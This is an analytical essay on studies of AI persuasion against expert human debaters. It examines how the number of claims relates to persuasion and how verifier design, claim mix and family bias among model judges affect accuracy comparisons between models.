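### AI against expert humans

The four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cover a wider range of claim counts. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of the experiments measured attitudes to ten UK policies. The software randomly matched each participant with an AI model or a human persuader, without revealing which.

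The human persuaders included 132 ordinary survey participants, 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI models, using the information prompt from the core study, still moved attitudes 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

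The AI models had an obvious advantage over the debaters in length and speed. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore added a constrained AI that wrote about as much as the debaters, at about the same speed. It made 12 claims per conversation, compared with roughly 37 for the unconstrained AI, and persuaded people 4.2 points less (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5). This made it about as persuasive as debaters who had returned after eight hours of coaching.

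The researchers then compared 13 conditions from the first two experiments (four groups of humans and nine AI conditions). The average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. If only accurate claims persuaded people, counting inaccurate ones too should have made the prediction worse, so the researchers suggest that the number of claims matters whether or not they are accurate.

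### What 13 averages can establish

Thirteen averages are enough to show that claims and persuasion rise together, but with so few points, a 95% interval for the correlation of 0.89 runs from about 0.67 to 0.97. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.89 among humans alone, which is based on four points.

The gap between 0.89 and 0.75 is less secure. Whether chance could produce it depends on how closely the two counts are correlated across the conditions. A standard test for comparing two such predictors gives a *p*-value of about 0.03 if that correlation is 0.95, and about 0.13 if it is 0.90. A single AI model that was very persuasive and often wrong could also create most of the gap. The data are public, so anyone could check whether the gap remains when each condition is left out in turn.

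Errors by the verifier could also produce the gap. If it rejects many true but obscure claims, its count of accurate claims is a poor measure of how many true claims people heard. The total count doesn't depend on the verifier, so it could predict persuasion better even if only true claims had an effect.

One result is hard to explain by the number of claims alone. Coaching raised the number of claims debaters made per conversation by 1.6, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to about 4.6. The constrained AI made 12. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 4.6 to 12 is almost as large as the step from 12 to 37, so if the number of claims explained persuasion, the constrained AI should have beaten the coached debaters by about 3.6 points. The actual difference was 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6). Either each of the debaters' claims persuaded more, or the limits on length and speed made the AI less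 persuasive in some way besides reducing its number of claims.

Comparisons between studies also suggest that the number of claims doesn't determine persuasion by itself. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* made about 8.5 claims per conversation, and support rose by 12.6 points in the group that saw no disclosure. The unconstrained AI made more than four times as many claims and moved attitudes by 13.9 points, though the two studies covered different issues and measured persuasion differently.

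### Claims, length and effort

A message with more claims is usually longer, and a longer message may look as if its writer knows more or has tried harder. Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of claims and the number of words into the same statistical model and found that claims had the stronger association with persuasion. This helps distinguish claims from length, but the constrained AI condition changed words, speed and claims together, so it can't separate their effects.

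The researchers offer three explanations for the association and say their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little to the persuasive effect. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener finds convincing. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one. In that case, false claims would work as well as true ones as long as nobody noticed they were false.

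*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the length and content of GPT-4's replies separately. The researchers analysed 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and talked with the model, which argued against it. When the model had to be as brief as it could while still persuading, its replies were about half as long, but the effect on belief was much the same. When it had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, the effect fell substantially.

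This is good evidence that length was not what persuaded people. It is less clear that facts alone persuaded them, because the instruction removed reasoning along with the facts. The groups with special instructions had only 127 to 164 people each. Costello and colleagues had planned for enough people to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a loss from brevity that was smaller than half.

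### Whether people notice

We would expect false claims to persuade less if people could recognise them. But when Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert humans, participants' answers to the question about lying were almost uncorrelated with the share of claims that were inaccurate (*r* = 0.05). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The core study used that feeling as an alternative measure of information density, so a high rating there doesn't show that people learned anything true.

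The question about lying is an imperfect test, since someone may suspect a mistake without suspecting a lie. But Jones and colleagues found something similar when they measured people's choices. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely on a consistently right model 67% of the time and on a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants didn't learn to distrust the wrong model.

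Arguing for the truth helped only when participants were already very confident of their answer. The questions were deliberately hard (students got 47% right in a preliminary test), so people may do better on subjects they know well. Judging a political chatbot's claims about obscure research is more like answering the hard questions, and nobody tells users afterwards which claims were false.

### Whether "trade-off" is a fair name

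Hackenburg and colleagues describe a "potential tradeoff between persuasiveness and accuracy". Press coverage tended to omit the qualification "potential". The Decoder used the heading "The truth trade-off" and described lower accuracy as the downside of focusing on information. The news site DIGIT, however, reported the AI Security Institute's caution that the findings don't imply that inaccurate claims are more persuasive, and that models may simply run out of reliable material.

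In the core study, larger models with the same conversational training were both more persuasive and more accurate, and training on persuasive conversations raised accuracy without a detectable loss of persuasion. The study therefore doesn't show a general trade-off, in which gaining more of one requires giving up some of the other. The term does fairly describe what happened when the researchers used particular methods on particular models, such as giving the March 2025 GPT-4o the information prompt.

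A model that has to defend a false claim may face a trade-off between accuracy and persuasion. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, the prompt requiring accuracy was associated with about 4 points less persuasion when the model did promote the theory, but only about 2 points less when it argued against the theory. A persuader with plenty of true evidence loses little by being honest, but one with a weak case may lose more.

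A direct test would check a model's claims before the participant sees them. One group would get the original messages, a second would get messages with the false claims replaced by true ones of similar length and relevance, and a third would get messages with the false claims deleted. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of falsehood, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of the number of claims. The March 2025 GPT-4o made about ten inaccurate claims per conversation under the information prompt, so the first two groups would differ far more in their number of false claims than the groups in the fabrication experiment did. If each false claim persuaded people by 0.1 points more than a true one, roughly 7,000 participants in the first two groups would be enough to detect the difference.

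## When the scores can be used to compare models

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out more than two years later. GPT-4.5 scored about as badly as their version of Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model. They see "a concerning decline" in accuracy among the newest and largest commercial models. The scores support that conclusion only if the models differed in truthfulness and not in something else that affects the scores.

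### Five comparisons from the core study

The last column of the table shows how much the verifier's sensitivity would have to change to produce each difference by itself, assuming that 80% of claims are true in both conditions. Under that assumption, a one-point change in sensitivity changes measured accuracy by 0.8 points.

| Comparison | Study | Difference in share of accurate claims (points) | Change in sensitivity that would produce it (points) |
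|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 instead of GPT-3.5 | 2 | about −13 | −16 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3 | −12.5 | −16 |
| Llama models, selecting the most persuasive reply | 2 | −2.2 | −3 |
| Llama models, fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | 2 | +4.9 | +6 |
| Open models, ten times the computing power | 1 and 2 | +5.0 | +6 |

None of these differences is plausibly due to chance. Within each study, the software assigned people to models at random, and every model got the same mix of issues and prompts. But the validation covered only the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so nobody knows whether the verifier recognises other models' true claims equally well. Its sensitivity could easily differ by 3 points between models without anyone noticing. A 16-point difference is less plausible but still possible, since Fiedler found large differences in how well one judge graded two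 models' exam answers.

The comparison by computing power has the best design. Hackenburg and colleagues gave all the open models the same later training, on 100,000 ordinary conversations, so the models differed mainly in size and original training. Their computing power varied by a factor of about 5,000, and the fitted slope implies a rise of about 18 points over that range. Verifier errors would have to differ greatly between large and small models to produce that rise. They might differ somewhat, because very small models write garbled sentences that an extractor can misread.

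The effect of selecting replies is small and appears only in the Llama models. For commercial models, selecting replies changed accuracy by −1.2 points in Study 2 (95% interval −3.2 to 0.8) and −0.3 points in Study 3 (−1.1 to 0.5), and made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers suggest that a commercial model's candidate replies may resemble each other more, so choosing among them makes less difference.

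Even for Llama, the lower score doesn't mean the model became less truthful about any given subject. Conversations in Study 2 contained about five claims on average, and selection added 1.15. If the added claims were 12 points less accurate than the rest, they would account for the whole 2.2-point drop.

Fine-tuning added 0.42 claims per conversation, so Llama didn't become more accurate by saying less. The training examples were 9,270 persuasive conversations from Study 1, and GPT-4o was the only persuader in that study's second round. Llama may have learned from GPT-4o to use safer facts. It may also have learned to make the kinds of claims that a GPT-4o verifier tends to accept.

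### When models make different kinds of claims

A model that makes vague claims can score higher than one that makes specific claims, even if both are equally accurate on each type of claim. This happens when the vague model makes a larger share of the types that are easier to get right.

| Type of claim | Accuracy of both models | Share of the cautious model's claims | Share of the detailed model's claims |
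|---|---|---|---|
| General ("insulation lowers heating bills") | 95% | 60% | 20% |
| Well-known figure | 85% | 30% | 30% |
| Finding from a named study | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| **Overall accuracy** | | **88.5%** | **74.5%** |

The 14-point gap comes entirely from the mix of claims. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they compare death rates in a town of pensioners and a town of students. They solve it by calculating what each town's death rate would be if both had the same age distribution, which they call direct standardisation. For claims, the formula is

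standardised accuracy = Σ *w*ₖ × *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is a model's accuracy on claims of type *k*, and *w*ₖ is the weight given to that type for every model. If we use the average of the two mixes (40%, 30% and 30%), both models score 81.5%.

Now suppose the detailed model is worse at citing studies and gets only 50% of those claims right. Its raw score falls to 69.5%, 19 points below the cautious model's, and its standardised score is 78.5%, 3 points below the cautious model's. So 3 points of the raw gap come from lower accuracy and the other 16 from the different mix of claims.

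The size of the standardised gap depends on the weights. It would be 1 point with the cautious model's mix of claims and 5 points with the detailed model's mix. If each model were better at a different type of claim, the choice of weights could determine which model scored higher. Researchers should therefore publish the accuracy for each type of claim as well as the standardised total.

Standardisation also removes one kind of differential error. Suppose the verifier fails to recognise true claims more often when they concern obscure studies than when they concern well-known figures, but its error rate within each type is the same for all models. These errors lower the detailed model's raw score more, because it cites more studies, but they lower both models' standardised scores equally.

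This works only if the types are narrow enough. If the cautious model cites only famous studies and the detailed model cites little-known ones, "finding from a named study" still mixes easy and hard claims. The cautious model may also make too few claims of some types to measure its accuracy on them. With 1,500 claims in total, it would have only 150 about named studies, and the standard error for that type would be 4 points even if the claims were independent.

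A standardised score shows which model is more reliable when both make the same kinds of claims. A person choosing a chatbot may care more about the accuracy of what each one actually tells people, which also depends on the mix of claims it makes. A model that avoids mentioning studies it can't cite accurately is behaving well, but a standardised score would not reflect that.

Hackenburg and colleagues don't report accuracy by type of claim, so we can't tell how much of GPT-4.5's lower accuracy comes from the mix of claim types it produced. GPT-3.5 may have made less specific claims. It was about 3 points less persuasive than GPT-4.5 in Study 2, and less persuasive models in these experiments have often made fewer claims.

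### Claim counts, prompts and users

Under most prompts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made about three times as many claims as the August 2024 version. The August version under the information prompt made about as many claims as the March version under the other prompts. Comparing them under those prompts reduces the gap between their scores from 12.5 points to 6, though the information prompt puts the August version at a disadvantage. A better comparison would use the first three claims from each conversation under the same prompt.

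Excluding conversations without claims can't explain why the March version scored lower. Under the information prompt, almost every conversation contained a claim, and the gap was even larger.

The 12.5-point gap is an average that depends on how often each prompt was used. The March version scored 22 points lower under the information prompt and 11 points lower under the others. Only an eighth of conversations used the information prompt. If half had, the overall gap would have been about 17 points, with the same models and participants. The ranking depended less on the prompt than the size of the gap did. The four models in Study 3 finished in the same order under the information prompt as under the others combined, with the August GPT-4o first, then GPT-4.5, the March GPT-4o and Grok 3.

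Participants affect the scores too, because they reply differently to each model. The scores still fairly measure the accuracy of what people hear from each model, but they don't show how the models would respond to the same person saying the same thing.

### Whether a verifier favours its own family

The verifier in the core study, a version of GPT-4o, rated claims by four OpenAI models and by models from Meta, Alibaba and xAI. If it was more lenient towards OpenAI's models, comparisons across developers would be unfair.

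To measure such favouritism, researchers have to separate it from real differences in quality, since a judge may score its own answers higher because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) does this by subtracting a trusted judgment of each answer from the judge's own score. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, point out that a judge may be lenient towards everybody, so they use a regression that also includes other models' answers. A simplified version for claims would be

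verifier's score = *a* + *b* × human score + *g* × *F* + error

where *F* is 1 if the persuader belongs to the verifier's family and 0 otherwise, and *g* is the favouritism in points. Suppose humans give an OpenAI model an average of 75 and Grok 65, and *b* is 0.9. The difference in quality should then produce a 9-point gap in the verifier's scores. If the actual gap is 16 points, *g* is 7.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models answer 596 questions and summarisation tasks, and then rate all the answers. Three trained people also rated each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores to their own answers, and to answers from other models in their families, than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias towards their own answers, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own.

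These estimates combine six qualities, such as helpfulness and conciseness, and only one concerns factual accuracy. The human ratings were also noisy, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28. (The raters all agreed 81% of the time, but alpha tends to be low when most answers get the same high score.) Because noisy human scores don't fully account for quality, if GPT-4o's answers were better than average, some of that advantage would show up as favouritism.

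More recent results are mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text and found that every model favoured its own output, though GPT-4o did so relatively little. Models based on Alibaba's Qwen also favoured one another in 9 of 12 pairings. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely models respond in situations involving children, found no strong tendency for judges to be lenient towards models from their own family. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports no detectable preference among models for their own text.

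Differences between tasks may explain some of the disagreement. According to *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), models favour their own output most clearly when they judge the quality of free-form text. The paper tested whether models resist corrections to their own drafts when a program can verify the correction, and found little or no favouritism. Checking a claim against web pages is closer to that task than to judging writing quality, although the verifier still has to use its judgment when sources are missing or conflict.

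The core study's procedure also removes much of the style that a judge might recognise. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that links favouritism to how predictable a text is to the judge. In the core study, GPT-4o rewrote every claim as a stand-alone statement before the verifier received it, so claims from Grok and Llama were worded much like claims from OpenAI's models. This should weaken any preference for a familiar style, but not any tendency to accept errors that the verifier shares with the persuader.

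Most of the comparisons in the first table are within one developer's models, so family favouritism would largely cancel out. It could affect Grok 3's comparison more, but Grok 3 scored 27 points below GPT-4.5 under the information prompt, and a bias of a few points wouldn't change that result much. The fine-tuned Llama models had learned partly from GPT-4o's conversations, so a small bias towards GPT-4o's typical claims could account for some of their 4.9-point gain. The validation sample can't be used to estimate *g* because it contains messages from only one model.

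### GPT-4.5 in two studies

GPT-4.5's accuracy rose by an unexplained 12 to 16 points between Studies 2 and 3. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the August 2024 GPT-4o in both studies, and its accuracy rose too, which suggests that the rise didn't come from a change to GPT-4.5 itself.

| Model and prompt | Inaccurate claims, Study 2 | Inaccurate claims, Study 3 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
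| GPT-4.5, other prompts | 29.5% | 18.0% | 39% |
| GPT-4.5, information prompt | 44.3% | 27.8% | 37% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), other prompts | 18.0% | 10.5% | 42% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), information prompt | 26.7% | 15.6% | 42% |

In each row the share of inaccurate claims fell by about two-fifths. The close match is partly luck, since the information-prompt rows for Study 2 come from only about 170 conversations per model, but it still suggests that something affected both models in the same way. The verifier in Study 3 seems to have accepted two in five of the claims that it would have rejected in Study 2.

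The persuasion results also suggest that the conversations themselves didn't change much between the two studies. Without the selection of replies, the August GPT-4o moved attitudes by 8.5 points in Study 2 and 8.6 in Study 3. GPT-4.5 moved them by 11.4 points in Study 2 and 10.5 in Study 3, a drop that chance could easily produce.

The prompts and issues were the same in both studies. When the researchers selected replies for persuasiveness, they chose from at least 12 candidates in Study 2 and from 20 in Study 3. But selection had no clear effect on the accuracy of commercial models in either study, so it can't explain a rise of 7 to 16 points. The methods section doesn't give fact-checking dates for each study or a version date for the verifier, so OpenAI may have updated the verifier between the studies. A change in the extractor, or in how participants talked to the models, could also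 have affected both persuaders' scores.

The published methods don't identify the cause, but I think a change in the extraction or checking is most likely, because both models' accuracy scores changed while their persuasiveness stayed about the same. Rating old claims again would test only the checking, so researchers would also have to repeat the extraction on old messages.

The ratio between the two models' scores was much more stable than the scores themselves. GPT-4.5's share of inaccurate claims was 1.6 to 1.7 times GPT-4o's in Study 2, and 1.7 to 1.8 times in Study 3. GPT-4.5 therefore scored worse than the August GPT-4o in both studies, even though its own share of inaccurate claims changed between them.

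GPT-3.5 took part only in Study 2, so its score should be compared with GPT-4.5's score from that study. About 18% of GPT-3.5's claims in Study 2 were inaccurate, compared with about 31% of GPT-4.5's. GPT-4.5's figure was about 19% in Study 3, but this doesn't show that the two models were equally accurate, because GPT-3.5's figure might also have been lower in that study. If it had also fallen by two-fifths, it would have been about 11%, and the gap between the models would have been 8 percentage points, compared with 13 in Study 2.

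### Making a fairer comparison

The simplest precaution is to test all the models at the same time, on the same issues, and check all their claims in one batch. When that isn't possible, researchers can include one unchanged model in every study. Studies 2 and 3 both happened to include the August GPT-4o. If that model's score changes between studies, the studies' scores aren't directly comparable. Keeping the model and issues fixed makes the studies only slightly less realistic at first, but over the years developers withdraw old models and people start arguing about other issues.

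To match the claims across models, researchers could sort them by type after the conversations and standardise the mix, which leaves the conversations unchanged. A more intrusive option is to tell every model to make the same number of claims of each type. This would give enough examples of each type but would make the persuaders sound formulaic.

Models don't follow such instructions exactly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length of the AI's messages in their experiments with expert humans, some models kept overshooting the target and others undershot it. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day. If *E* is the desired average, *p* is the share of the sample collected so far, and *M* is the model's average up to that point, the next target is

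(*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

The same formula could equalise the number of claims. Suppose the goal is 10 claims per conversation, and a model has averaged 13 over the first 40% of the sample. Its target for the rest is (10 − 0.4 × 13) / 0.6, or 8. The models' averages would then match, but early participants would have heard more claims per conversation than later ones. Equalising the averages would also hide the difference between a model that normally makes 3 claims per conversation and one that makes 9.

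Fixing what the user says would remove the effect of steering. Researchers could send the same recorded opening message to every model and compare the first replies, as Lin and colleagues did with 12 models. A fixed script doesn't work beyond the first reply, because the person's second message was a response to a different argument. First replies may also be unrepresentative, since the gap between the candidates in Lin and colleagues' American experiment shrank as conversations went on.

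One compromise is to take real conversations up to a certain point, have every model write the next message, and score only that message. The user's words are then real and identical for all models, but each model has to continue an argument it didn't start. Another option is to have a language model play the user. It can respond sensibly to each persuader, but different persuaders will steer it differently, and it may not ask the questions a real person would.

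Researchers can use several verifiers without changing the conversations, and ideally at least one would come from a developer whose models aren't in the comparison. *CAREBench* combined three judges and compared their verdicts with human labels. Agreement (kappa) was 0.55 with weighted judges and 0.50 when each judge counted equally. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed least with the humans and was the least stable judge by itself, so a study that used only that model could have reached different conclusions. But several verifiers can make the same mistake when they all rely on the same web pages.

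Human labels for every model would address that problem and would also show whether the verifier is biased towards models from its own family. The drawback is mainly the labour required. In the earlier example, detecting a 5-point difference between two conditions took 340 labels per condition. At that rate, the 19 models in the core study would need 6,460 labels, or about 540 hours of work at five minutes per label. The four models in Study 3 would take about 113 hours. Human labelling doesn't make the conversations less realistic, though raters who see isolated claims lack the context of the argument that participants had.

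Reporting the numbers of accurate and inaccurate claims as well as their shares doesn't make an experiment less realistic, and it sometimes settles a comparison between models. Under the information prompt, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 both made about 16 accurate claims per conversation, but Grok 3 made about 19 inaccurate ones and GPT-4.5 made about 6. If the verifier's ratings are sound, GPT-4.5 did better on both measures.

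The two versions of GPT-4o are harder to rank. Under the same prompt, the March version made about 17 accurate claims and 10.5 inaccurate ones, compared with about 9 and 1.7 for the August version. The March version's share of accurate claims is much lower, but it gave people nearly twice as many of them. If an inaccurate claim does as much harm as an accurate one does good, the two versions are nearly level, and if it does more harm, the August version is better.
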